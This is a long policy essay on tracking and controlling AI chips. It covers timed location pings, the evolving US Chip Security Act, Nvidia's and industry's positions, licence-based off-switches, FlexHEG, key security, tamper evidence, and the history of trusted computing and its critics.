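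A late reply is weak evidence of smuggling, and so is no reply, since the chip may be broken, switched off or disconnected. A sudden change in a chip's usual delay could mean that someone has moved it or that an internet provider has changed its routes. IAPS suggests that regulators would probably monitor groups of chips with something in common, such as the same buyer. That should make false alarms easier to recognise, because a network fault would delay every chip in the building at once.

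IAPS thinks that the method would deter most smugglers but that moderately or highly skilled ones could still manipulate it. A central register of who bought each chip and where it is supposed to be would make large-scale cheating much harder for anyone but a state.

### What the checks would cost

IAPS estimated that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, because $1 million would pay for only ten such servers for four years. Ten might be enough to watch a few smuggling routes, but not to cover the world's data centres. Even the higher estimate is small compared with the value of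 the chips. Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation which found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months.

Engineers have tried the method on Nvidia H100s in servers rented from Google's cloud. James Petrie, who designed the embedded off-switches, told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows the necessary key is already in the processors. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* also treats the H100 demonstrations as evidence that the technology is ready. The demonstrations show that a current chip can give a signed reply that a server can time, but neither account mentions a test against an owner trying to cheat or on a large number of chips.

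Two sources told Reuters that Alphabet tracks its own AI chips in a similar way across its data centres to protect against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. This may be a precedent at scale, but Alphabet owns both the chips and the buildings, so it doesn't have to deal with a hostile owner.

The fullest assessment is *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), written by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They judged each method by whether outsiders could verify it and whether it was accurate, secure and repeatable. Only timed pings and physical inspections met all four criteria. Satellite positioning, inventory software and video inspections were among the methods that failed.

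Feldgoise and colleagues then simulated more than ten million scenarios to compare the cost-effectiveness of inspections and pings. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario, Feldgoise told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* The result still relies on the simulation's assumptions, but because it held in every scenario, it does not depend on any one of them. Inspectors would still have to follow up on suspicious pings, since servers can't be seized remotely.

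CSET concluded that pings would help enforcement at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". They would give investigators leads and force smugglers to spend money on evasion. CSET also warned that the method has significant shortcomings that had received too little attention. Feldgoise thinks it is impossible to know how much smuggling the checks would deter, or how much already takes place. One estimate is that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, but statistical models rely on guesses about schemes that nobody has caught.

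A GPU may pass from its designer to a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, so the company that first exported it may not know where it should be. CSET therefore recommends that a single body track each chip's intended location, even when the chip changes hands. It also recommends that an independent third party operate the landmarks to avoid conflicts of interest, since a chip designer, for instance, might not want to discover that a large customer was a smuggler.

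### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Eight House members from both parties introduced their version on 15 May, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The bill covered chips in the export categories 3A090 and 3A001.z (US labels for advanced chips under export control) and computers that contain them.

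The first text of the US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to make location checks a condition of export. Each chip would have needed a built-in or physical security mechanism that verified its location. Export licence holders would also have had to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had reached the wrong user or had been tampered with.

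That text also ordered a study of stronger measures, including two that went well beyond location: checking what a chip was computing, and finding ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. If Commerce found such a measure appropriate, it would have had to require it within two years of the study. A GPU that slowed down after a smuggler moved it would fit the second description, so the bill could have led to a kill switch, although it did not use that term.

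A redraft in July, also titled the US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), appears to strike both measures from the study. It also listed what would count as a location check:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic certifications by a company with US headquarters that keeps secure control of the chips
- pings from a trusted landmark server
- any other method that Commerce finds can establish location with "significant confidence"

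The first two need nothing from the chip. An inspector with a list of serial numbers could satisfy the Act.

The July draft also added a clause under which nothing in the Act "shall be construed as directing" Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing makes a device work only inside a set area.) The clause also covers mechanisms that would weaken a chip's cybersecurity, and mandatory location hardware.

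The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, says it "explicitly forbids these mechanisms". The July wording is weaker. It does not order Commerce to demand a kill switch, but it also does not stop a chipmaker from building one, and it may not stop Commerce from demanding one under another law.

On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to none, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. This version had longer deadlines and looser duties than the earlier one. The blogger Rehman (2026) quotes the revised text at length in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*.

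| Provision | May 2025 | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks required within | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year |
| Study of stronger mechanisms due after | 1 year | 2 years | 2 years |
| If Commerce finds one appropriate | It must require it | It must require it | It may require it |

Rehman, who claims no legal experience, points out that under the March text stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory until about four years after enactment. Rehman also objects to "periodic" audits, because smugglers who know when an audit is coming can prepare for it. This criticism is sound, but Commerce could address it by ordering surprise audits.

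The committee's March text also changed the reporting duty. The 2025 texts required a company to report evidence that something was wrong. The March text requires a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone illegally to a country of concern, after a reasonable time to investigate or make repairs. This is a large change for timed pings, because a late reply is a failure to confirm even when the chip is where it should be. Suppose that 2% of a million exported chips failed a monthly check and that their owners could not fix the problem in time. Commerce would receive reports on 20,000 chips a month, most of them probably in the right place.

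Supporters disagree about who would choose the method. The Heritage Foundation says companies would, while Rehman believes Commerce would. The March text requires Commerce to write the rule, so Commerce could presumably name one method or let companies decide. CSET recommends letting companies choose at first, then settling on the best method or methods after a trial period.

### Where the Act stood in December 2026

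The Act was not yet law, but its sponsors had attached it to the defence authorisation bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include it along with two other bills on chip exports. Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

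On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the bill would require businesses to track their chips and that the House could vote on it that week. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) relays Bloomberg's report that Congress was on track to pass the measures within days. Neither account mentions whether the clause on kill switches survived the negotiations.

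The other two bills would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. Hendrix (2026) records in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* that Scott complained about Chinese developers remotely using American chips located in places such as Singapore and Malaysia. Location checks would not catch this, because the chips are where they should be. The defence bill in the package would address it by requiring licences for remote access.

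### What the industry has said

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Act from early on. In July 2025 it joined other trade groups in a letter that called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full technical review first, Transformer reported. In March 2026 the association called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

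Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the Act, gave a different account in November. He told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives "never put anything in writing", but that they reacted in technical discussions by saying "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

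Foster's account relies on his memory of private conversations, and it supports his own bill. But he is a former physicist who has designed chips, and the H100 demonstrations also support what he says. He and the association may also be talking about different things. People have already made chips answer a ping, but a worldwide system that catches smugglers without giving officials too many false alarms to handle is still untested. "Infeasible" is harder to defend if the Act accepts on-site audits, which companies have long used to check their stock.

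Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking cannot work at scale because chips sit inside servers within complicated and often opaque infrastructure. Timed pings avoid much of this problem because the chip itself replies to the landmark, whatever infrastructure surrounds it. An occasional check of roughly which country a chip is in would be enough for export controls.

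In December 2025 Nvidia announced its own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Nvidia would not say at the time whether the software could prevent smuggling. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds", companies that mainly rent out GPUs, to use the software if they are outside the United States. US officials could then use the records in audits, according to Faisal.

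Three days later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, testified before Scott's committee. He said the software's purpose was "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling" (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He added that no company could stop smuggling alone and that government and industry needed to work together. Under questioning, he told Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In 2025 he had said there was no evidence of any diversion.

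Nvidia's change of position greatly weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible for cooperative customers, but it matters less for uncooperative ones. A researcher told Transformer that smugglers often import chips legally through a shell company in a country such as Malaysia, relabel them and send them to China, after which the company disappears. A contract requiring such a company to run monitoring software would do little to constrain it. The software might still show that a batch of chips had stopped reporting, if someone had a record of where those chips should be. The Act would let Commerce keep such a record but would not require it to, an omission Rehman regrets.

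Nvidia still opposes kill switches. In 2025, after China questioned the security of its chips, the company said they contained none. Other critics worry that tracking itself would create new weaknesses that attackers could exploit.

### When a location report becomes a usage control

A location report is an attestation with a time attached, and does not by itself control how a chip is used. Any consequences come from people who act on the report, such as an investigator who visits or an exporter who refuses the next order.

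Each mobile phone sends an identity number when it joins a network, and the network can refuse to connect it if the number is on a list of stolen phones. The network does the blocking, so the phone needs no lock of its own. This method would not stop a smuggled GPU from computing, because a GPU can train a model in a building with no outside connection. Stopping it would require a lock inside the chip itself.

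IAPS calls this "region locking" and compares it to printer cartridges that work only in printers from the same region. A chip that could not verify its location might shut down entirely, or its links to other chips might be slowed until the owner explained the failure. Before the Act existed, Reuters reported that Foster wanted regulators to write rules for tracking chips and for preventing them from booting without a proper export licence. The Act's main requirement covers only tracking.

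As with workload classifiers, errors would do more harm if a chip acted on them automatically. A hospital in Penang could lose the use of its GPUs because an internet provider changed a route. A region lock would be unusable if its error rate were near the one IAPS expects for the strict limit. It would need many nearby landmarks, a long grace period and some way to appeal. IAPS's milder option, slower links, would at least leave small jobs almost unaffected.

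If chips already needed a licence to compute, the issuer could enforce a region lock by timing each chip's reply before signing its next licence and refusing to sign if the reply came too slowly. The chip would check only the signature and the allowance, as in Petrie's firmware design, and would not need to determine its own location. The region lock would combine a location check and a licence check that were built for separate purposes, and the issuer could redraw its boundary without changing the chip.

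## The objection that a control can be turned to other ends

An issuer that can redraw the boundary of a region lock can also refuse a licence for reasons that have nothing to do with smuggling. Critics of hardware controls can build a general argument on this:

1. A control that can stop misuse can stop any use.
2. The key may not stay with the people who first held it. A thief could steal it, a court could order its holder to use it, or a worse government could inherit it.
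3. Chips last for years and are hard to repair, so a bad rule or a design flaw would last too.
4. The control may therefore create more risk than it removes.

The opening claim is true of a licence that halts the whole chip, but not of every control. A cap on fast links between chips could do little harm to a hospital with a single server, and a location check without a lock cannot stop a chip from running. The objection applies mainly to licences and to processors that enforce rules someone else can update.

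### When someone steals or loses the key

Stealing the private key for Petrie's embedded off-switches would have the opposite effect from destroying it. A thief could sign unlimited licences, so smuggled chips would run freely, and a hospital using the same kind of chip to read scans would notice nothing. If an attacker instead destroyed every copy of the key, nobody could sign another licence, and each chip would stop when its allowance ran out. The authority could not recover by creating a new key pair, because the maker builds the matching public key into the circuit.

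With three-day licences, the hospital would have at most three days to move its work to older machines or send urgent scans elsewhere. A cloud company with 100,000 GPUs would have nowhere to move its customers, because its competitors' chips would stop in the same week. If the chips instead slowed to 1% of normal speed, as in RAND's version, a scan that normally took 30 seconds to analyse would take 50 minutes.

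Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups of the key in several places, storing it in certified secure hardware, and using a different key for each batch of chips. With ten equal batches, destroying one key would disable a tenth of the chips, and a hospital that had bought from two batches would keep some of its GPUs.

None of this helps against a court order or a change of government, because whoever takes over the key also gets the backups. A refused licence has the same effect on the hospital as a destroyed key, except that the authority can reverse the refusal. A single authority may also have several purposes from the start. CNAS suggested that the maker or a regulator could renew licences, and would withhold them from people who obtained chips in breach of export controls and from users who refused "a legally required verification process".

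A stolen key is more dangerous if the thief can use it to sign new rules. In Petrie's design, a signature can only add to a chip's allowance, so a thief could keep chips running but not switch them off. FlexHEG, the sealed design with a guarantee processor, accepts signed updates that change what the processor does. A thief who could sign such updates might stop honest owners' chips or copy their data.

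### How many signatures to require

Joint signing protects against a single theft and against a single bad government. Suppose that $n$ organisations each hold a key, and that a chip accepts a licence only if $k$ of them have signed it. A thief then has to steal $k$ keys. But the licence lapses unless enough holders renew it, so the chips stop if $n-k+1$ holders lose their keys or refuse to sign. The two numbers always have the same sum:

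$$k + (n-k+1) = n+1.$$

Each extra signature that makes theft harder therefore makes a shutdown easier. The table assumes that each key has a 5% chance of being stolen and a 5% chance of being lost over the life of the chips, and that all these events are independent.

| Signatures needed | Chance that a thief can sign | Chance that the chips stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
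| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |

Requiring three signatures out of five cuts both risks about fortyfold. The reduction would be smaller in practice, because holders who bought the same model of secure storage would share its flaws, and allied governments might all refuse to sign at once.

Proposals for joint control usually require approval from all or a majority of a group of governments. Requiring unanimity would protect best against theft, but it would also let any one government shut off everyone's chips. Under majority rule, three allies out of five could refuse to license chips in the other two countries. Ansari reports that nobody has built a prototype of joint approval for training runs, and that designers have not settled who the signatories would be or what happens when one does not respond. Ansari also notes that schemes requiring several countries to agree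 before anyone disables a chip exist only as concepts.

A designer could ease the conflict by separating renewals from new rules. Any two of five key holders might renew a licence under the existing rules, while a new rule would need all five. An honest owner's chip would then stop only if four holders refused to renew its licence, and a thief with two keys could keep chips running but not change the rules they enforced. FlexHEG's optional requirement to install an update every three months would undo this separation, because an owner who received no update could no longer use the chip.

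In *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) list stolen keys, deleted keys and faulty updates among the problems still to be solved. They also ask what would happen if the group could change which parties can vote. This matters because five governments could vote to leave the decision to one of them, which would recreate the single authority.

### What a control gives an attacker to aim at

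An attacker may not need the key if the control itself has a flaw. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an American group that campaigns against backdoors in encryption, made this argument against the Chip Security Act when its sponsors introduced it in 2025. Makers would sell the same chips at home and to allies, so an attacker who found a flaw in the location check might locate the chips in military and government systems, or use the check to break in and disable them. If those chips ran medical equipment or infrastructure without a backup, people could die.

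The Center adds that older chips would keep their flaws after the rules changed, and that extra components and power use would make American chips less attractive than Chinese ones. Its article does not disclose who funds it, so readers cannot tell whether chipmakers had a stake in the argument. Some supporters of the Act have a commercial interest in it. NBC News reports that GeoComply, which sells location checks, signed a letter backing the Act. In the same report, the chip industry's association warns that unproven features could undermine "global trust in American semiconductor technologies".

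The Center's argument about kill switches is now much weaker, because later drafts appear to drop the clause it relied on. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that a timed ping would need only a software update and is not a backdoor, because backdoors are hidden and undocumented. That is a fair point about the term, but a documented function can also have flaws.

A better reply is that code that answers a ping only has to sign a number. Someone who sent an unauthorised ping could locate the chip to within about 50 miles, by the Fund's estimate, but could not stop it from working. The leak of location data is therefore the Center's strongest point against the Act. A chip could reduce that risk by answering only landmarks that first proved their identity, and makers could leave the function out of chips for military customers. A flaw in the code might still let an attacker do more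 than send pings, but the code could be short enough to check thoroughly.

Shao (2026), in a note for a New York University law journal, also thinks the Act could harm the American chip industry. Shao blames the Act's ambiguous wording and lack of enforcement mechanisms, and recommends rewriting it.

The Center's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt calls while letting the government listen. Only one commercial phone ever used the chip. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a serious flaw that let users keep the encryption while shutting the government out. The Center wrongly describes this flaw as allowing unauthorised access through the backdoor. Clipper is therefore a better example of a control that its targets could evade than of one that outsiders turned against its users.

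The Center's concern about attackers is more persuasive for stronger controls. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* concedes that an added processor will "inevitably add complexity" and give attackers more to target, and that this one may look especially worrying because it has extensive access to the AI chip. The report proposes a very simple processor and an open design that anyone could inspect. The processor would not have to contact a server, so an owner could keep the chips off the internet and carry in updates by hand. It could also improve security by encrypting the traffic between chips, which would make models harder to steal.

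Rohlf (2024), who writes the security blog struct, is less hopeful about firmware. Protected software often has the same kinds of flaws as ordinary operating systems, and a hostile state could extract the firmware and search it for them. Rohlf's main concern is whether an attacker has to repeat the work on every chip. If all the chips share one exploitable flaw, defeating a thousand takes little more work than defeating one. A shared flaw in an off-switch might let a smuggler bypass it, and might also let an attacker use it to shut down a hospital's GPUs. Sabotaging many chips would likewise take little more work than sabotaging one, provided the attacker could reach them.

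Attestation might not expose such an attack. Attacks on trusted execution environments published in 2025 and 2026 imply that a valid attestation is weak evidence about a machine that has been in a hostile owner's possession.

### Repairs and new rules arrive by the same route

A rule built into circuits is harder to defeat than one in firmware, as Rohlf points out, but it costs more and is hard to change. A maker can fix firmware with an update, but a smuggler will refuse an update that closes a loophole unless the chip stops working without it, as it would under FlexHEG.

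The objection's third premise conflicts with the fear that a control will change its purpose. If nobody can alter a control after the sale, both its flaws and its purpose are permanent. If its makers can repair it, they can also give it new rules. A critic can fairly make either complaint about a particular chip, but making one weakens the other.

FlexHEG's designers deliberately chose rules that can be changed. The aim in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo that set out the idea, is "maximum flexibility for the decision-makers without retooling the hardware". AI changes faster than data centres replace their chips, so a fixed rule could soon be useless or obstruct harmless work. Petrie and colleagues also hope updates would save governments from negotiating a new treaty for every new problem.

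According to *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024*, the processor could limit the size of a training run or require a model to pass a test before training continued. It could also keep the finished weights on the chips until the developer had shared test results with a regulator, or even given the weights to other treaty members or investors. A company that bought its chips under a simple training limit might later be unable to take its own model out of the data centre without handing over a copy.

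### Which designs can take on a new purpose

Controls differ in how much anyone could change after the sale.

| Design | What someone could change later |
|---|---|
| Seal that shows tampering | Nothing on the chip |
| Location check | What people do with the answer |
| Fixed set of linked chips | Nothing, unless the maker allows the cap to move |
| Embedded off-switch | The conditions for getting a licence |
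| Licence check in firmware | Those conditions and the check itself |
| FlexHEG | Any rule its processor can apply |

The embedded off-switch shows that a narrow circuit can give its controller broad power. The chip stops whether the issuer refuses a licence because of smuggling, an unpaid tax bill or the owner's politics. Petrie treats how authorities should decide as outside the paper's scope. An owner might be safer with a FlexHEG chip that had public rules and a guaranteed baseline of permitted work, even though its processor could do far more than the off-switch.

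The proposed purpose of licensing has already shifted without any change to the hardware. RAND's 2024 proposal was about chip exports. A year later, O'Gara and colleagues, including the RAND paper's lead author, described licensing as a tool for enforcing AI safety standards and building confidence between countries.

Security features in older devices have already been put to new uses. CNAS (2024) notes that video games use the trusted platform module, a security chip in PCs, to prevent cheating. The chip's makers promoted it as protection for the computer's owner, but games use it to check on the owner. Players who dislike cheats may welcome this, so a new purpose is not always worse. On storage devices, SanDisk asked for a protocol number for its usage control only 17 months after T10 adopted the general security commands.

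Rohlf's comparison with digital rights management is more relevant to how such controls might fail than to who might misuse them. Like copy protection, a limit on AI chips would have to work on devices held by people who want to defeat it. But the storage commands support the critics' worry about misuse, because a general way of giving a device instructions can be used to impose a restriction as easily as to provide a security feature.

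Some researchers would rather build narrower devices. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, a call for research proposals, acknowledges that flexible mechanisms would save work whenever governments wanted to verify something new, but says that narrow ones "might be technically easier and more desirable". *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the University of Oxford, describes an arrangement in which data centres would install narrow-purpose hardware, and the countries involved would build a separate data centre, which each had verified, to run the more complicated checks privately. The paper says this is possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort.

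That arrangement would put the flexible part in a building that both sides had inspected, rather than in every owner's chips. If one side wanted to run a new kind of check, the other could refuse and still use its own GPUs. But hardware that only collects evidence cannot stop a forbidden training run.

### The safeguards FlexHEG's designers offer

Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a global system for controlling compute would have "significant potential for abuse". Their main safeguard is to require several major states to approve every rule, so that no state could use the system for its own political ends. They also describe a version that only verifies claims and enforces nothing, which they say would give states no new coercive power. This is nearly right, although a government could still require a signed report before selling an owner more chips. It could not shut down the chips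 the owner already had.

*FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* suggests legal or even constitutional limits on the rules. It also argues that the technology would add little to the power of a determined government, which could let only licensed cloud companies buy advanced chips and order those companies to monitor their customers. That answers the worry about a government's own territory, where it can send police to a data centre, but it is less convincing about chips abroad. A government that cannot inspect a foreign hospital could still refuse to renew the hospital's licence, which is why Ansari expects many states to reject remote disablement.

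A stronger safeguard in the same report would let an owner who objected to a new rule return to a baseline that limited only the size of a cluster. Nobody could ever block that choice, so the safeguard would not depend on the restraint of whoever writes the rules. It would protect a hospital almost completely, but a company training a leading model much less.

A milder suggestion is to make up-to-date chips incompatible with outdated ones, which would pressure owners to accept new rules without disabling anything. The designers doubt that the pressure would be strong enough.

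### Evidence of tampering in place of resistance

Some of the danger to honest owners comes from trying to make a control impossible to defeat. The 2024 FlexHEG memo calls for a check that nobody can bypass without permanently disabling the device. It suggests a self-destruct mechanism that might go off if the device's own power supply failed. Occasional false alarms would be tolerable. If one chip in 10,000 destroyed itself by mistake each year, a cloud company with 100,000 chips would lose ten, probably far fewer than would fail in other ways. A fault common to all the sensors or batteries would be much worse, because it could destroy thousands of chips at once.

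A seal that only shows tampering cannot do this kind of damage. If it breaks by accident, the owner gets a visit from an inspector and the chip keeps working. Ansari argues that evidence of this sort is the right standard for governing AI hardware, and compares it to nuclear inspections, in which the aim is to detect cheating rather than make it physically impossible. How well it works depends on the adversary, and Ansari distinguishes three:

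- Companies trying to avoid fees or reports would mostly look for weaknesses in software. Signed firmware and similar existing protections could make evasion cost more than compliance.
- Well-funded groups in countries with weak enforcement could attack some chips physically. The chips would need real resistance, enough to make such attacks too expensive to be worthwhile.
- States could probably defeat the protection on any single chip, but repeating the work on thousands would be impractical even for them. Here the aim is to make sure that an attack leaves traces.

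Inspectors would not have to examine every chip to find those traces. Suppose a state had tampered with a fraction $f$ of its chips and inspectors checked $m$ of them at random. The chance of finding at least one altered chip would be about

$$1-(1-f)^m.$$

If the state had altered 1,000 chips out of 100,000, checking 300 would give a 95% chance of catching it. If it had altered only 100, the chance would fall to 26%. Sampling therefore works best for detecting evasion on the scale that large training runs need. The figures assume that every altered chip shows signs of tampering and that inspectors can choose freely from all 100,000 chips. A compromise at the factory might leave the seals intact, so inspectors would also have to compare finished chips with the approved design.

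Evidence of tampering is enough to deter a state that admits inspectors and would suffer if they caught it cheating. It does little against a smuggler whose data centre nobody has found, because no inspector will see the broken seal. It also would not stop a government that had already decided to leave the agreement. If inspectors came every three months, they might find the altered chips only after a training run had finished.

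## The objection that owners cannot trust a device that obeys others

Some critics object to owners depending on others for permission to use their devices, whether or not anyone abuses that power. A hospital whose GPUs need a regulator's licence cannot decide for itself whether they will run next month, even if every rule is fair, no licensing key is stolen and no chip has a flaw.

Even if the regulator never refuses a licence, the fear of refusal can impose costs on buyers, because they have to decide what to buy before the regulator has a track record. A hospital may keep old machines in reserve, and a government may pay for slower chips made domestically.

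Critics developed this objection in 2002 and 2003, during a dispute about ordinary PCs. In 2025, the Chinese government raised a version of it against Nvidia.

### Stallman and Anderson on trusted computing

The Trusted Computing Group worked on PCs before it turned to disk drives. Its TPM chip stores keys and can attest to the software that a PC is running. Microsoft planned to use similar hardware for Palladium, a protected part of Windows. This approach became known as trusted computing.

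In *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, Richard Stallman, the founder of the free-software movement, called trusted computing "treacherous computing". He objected that the hardware would keep its keys secret from the computer's owner. Programs could use those keys to decide which other programs ran and which files opened, and they would keep downloading new rules. If an owner refused the new rules, "some capabilities will automatically cease to function", which is close to how a compute licence works.

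Stallman objected to trusted computing, but not to encryption. He contrasted trusted computing with GPG, a free program for encrypting email. Someone who decrypts a GPG message can copy, forward or edit it, whereas under trusted computing the sender could let the recipient only read it. Stallman thought supporters were often right about the benefits of trusted computing, but he considered this unimportant because other methods could provide the same benefits without taking control from the owner.

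In *`Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (2003), Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, answered the question of whether PC security was a good thing by asking "security for whom?" He expected the new PCs to be more trustworthy for software companies and film studios, but less trustworthy for the people who owned the PCs.

Anderson also asked whether owners could turn the system off. He answered that they could, but they would lose the keys to their own files and bank accounts, so they might have more freedom but less choice. Owners of a GPU that runs at 1% of its speed without a licence are in the same position. They are free to do without the licence, but the GPU would then be too slow for the work they bought it to do.

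At a symposium in Berlin, Anderson imagined an American president in 2010 with two red buttons, one that launched missiles at China and one that turned off all of China's PCs. He asked which the Chinese would fear more. A heckler asked about the button for Europe's PCs.

In a 2015 postscript, Stallman called the TPM a "total failure" as a way to enforce copy protection and saw no immediate reason to avoid it. He had changed his mind by 2022 because the newer TPM 2 supported remote attestation. Google was also using attestation to check that Android phones ran an official version of the system, and some banking apps would not work on GrapheneOS, a modified version. A phone's owner can still install GrapheneOS but may lose the bank's app, the trade-off Anderson described. The critics understood the mechanism but were wrong about when this would happen and which device it would reach first.

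### Schoen's owner override

Seth Schoen, a technologist at EFF, thought the design could be fixed. In *Trusted Computing* (2003), he accepted most of it, including the isolated memory and the protected storage for keys, but saw a problem with attestation.

If a virus alters the browser on a PC, attestation lets the owner's bank detect the change and withhold account details. The bank can also detect a rival browser that the owner installed deliberately, and refuse to deal with it. The owner may decline to attest but cannot give a false answer. Schoen concluded that the design treated the owner as just another attacker.

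The proposed fix was an "owner override". According to Boing Boing's *Making trusted computing safe for Democracy* (2002), Schoen was working on the idea after trusted-computing engineers had asked how to redesign the system so that it mainly helped users. In *Give TCPA an Owner Override*, Schoen explained that a TPM keeps fingerprints of the PC's software in registers and signs them on request. With the override, an owner physically at the machine could make the TPM sign other values instead. The bank would receive a valid signature on whatever description the owner had chosen.

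A virus could not use the override, because it would lack the owner's credentials and could not be physically present. An attestation would therefore still reveal changes made without the owner's knowledge, but it would no longer reveal changes the owner wanted to hide. The table applies this to some of Schoen's examples.

| Event | Ordinary attestation | With an owner override |
|---|---|---|
| A virus alters a home PC | Others can detect it | Others can detect it |
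| An employee alters a company's PC | The company can detect it | The company can detect it |
| An owner installs a rival browser | Others can detect it | The owner can hide it |
| A player cheats in an online game | Others can detect it | The player can hide it |
| A volunteer's PC returns false results to a shared research project | The project can detect altered software | The volunteer can hide it |

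Princeton CITP's *Fixing Trusted Computing* supported the override as a way to remove most of the harm while keeping most of the security. Schoen reported that the companies in the Trusted Computing Group resisted it.

A contributor to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2003) could not decide between the override and a law against misusing attestation. Such a law might let a bank check for viruses but forbid it to exclude rival browsers. However, a company could easily present an anti-competitive rule as a security measure, so the law would require courts to tell the two apart, while the override would not.

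### What an override would do to an AI chip

An override defeats any control aimed at the owner. Schoen acknowledged that it would disappoint developers who wanted to trust remote computers "even while distrusting their owners". A regulator looking for a forbidden training run wants the same kind of trust, as does a government checking a rival's compliance with a treaty. If owners can choose what their chips attest, they can make a chip report approved firmware even when it is running something else.

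Some controls would still work after an override. A timed location check would, because an override changes the description of a chip's software and does not affect how far a signal has to travel. A licence check would also work if the chip still ran only firmware that the maker had signed, since the owner could misreport the firmware but not replace it. To defeat the licence, an owner would need a broader power, such as a key that could sign licences. But signed records of training runs would become worthless, and most proposals for using chips to verify international agreements depend on such records.

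The override would also hurt some of the people it was meant to protect. A cloud company owns its GPUs, and its customers rely on attestation to check that the company cannot read their data. With an override, the company could attest to a trusted execution environment that did not exist. In 2003 the override would mostly have enabled cheating in games and in volunteer research projects. Today it would also undermine confidential computing, which Nvidia sells. A hospital might need a chip that its owner cannot overrule before it sends patients' scans to a rented GPU.

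Anderson recorded a "mildly charitable" defence of trusted computing from Roger Needham, who had run Microsoft's research in Europe. Needham pointed out that people sometimes need protection from a device's owner, such as someone who wants to wind back a car's odometer before selling it. If owners' wishes always prevailed, as Schoen wanted for PCs, sellers could do this freely.

So the principle is too broad to cover every device. The odometer suggests a narrower one, that the more a control imposes on the owner, the better the reason it needs. An odometer keeps a record that the owner may not falsify, but it never stops the car. A chip that signed an accurate record of its work would impose about as much on its owner, but a licence imposes far more and so needs a better reason.

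### Clipper and the Pentium III serial number

Two products of the 1990s show how buyers respond to this kind of dependence. One was the Clipper chip, which encrypted phone calls but let the US government listen. Control was shared in a limited sense, because the government split each chip's key into two halves and gave them to two federal agencies so that no single official could decrypt a call. This gave some protection against a corrupt official, but little to a foreign company that distrusted the US government, which would have held both halves. The encryption method was also secret at first, so buyers could not have outside experts check it.

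Distrust may have contributed to Clipper's commercial failure, but the chip also had a serious flaw, and buyers could get other encryption without a government key.

In 1999 Intel gave each Pentium III processor a serial number that software could read. The number could not stop a program from running, but privacy groups feared that websites would use it to track people, and they called for a boycott. Intel offered a program to turn the number off and eventually left the number out of new processors.

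Anderson thought the number was a first step in a plan to build attestation into the processor. In his account, the protests seem to have made Intel pause and set up a consortium with Microsoft and others to "seek safety in numbers". That consortium became the Trusted Computing Group, the standards body behind the next such feature. If he was right, the protests that got the number removed also helped to create that group.

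### China's complaint about the H20

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in the H20, a weaker GPU Nvidia had made for China because of American export limits. The US had recently lifted a ban on selling it there, HotHardware reported. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a news report of the meeting. According to the regulator, American AI experts had "revealed" that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely.

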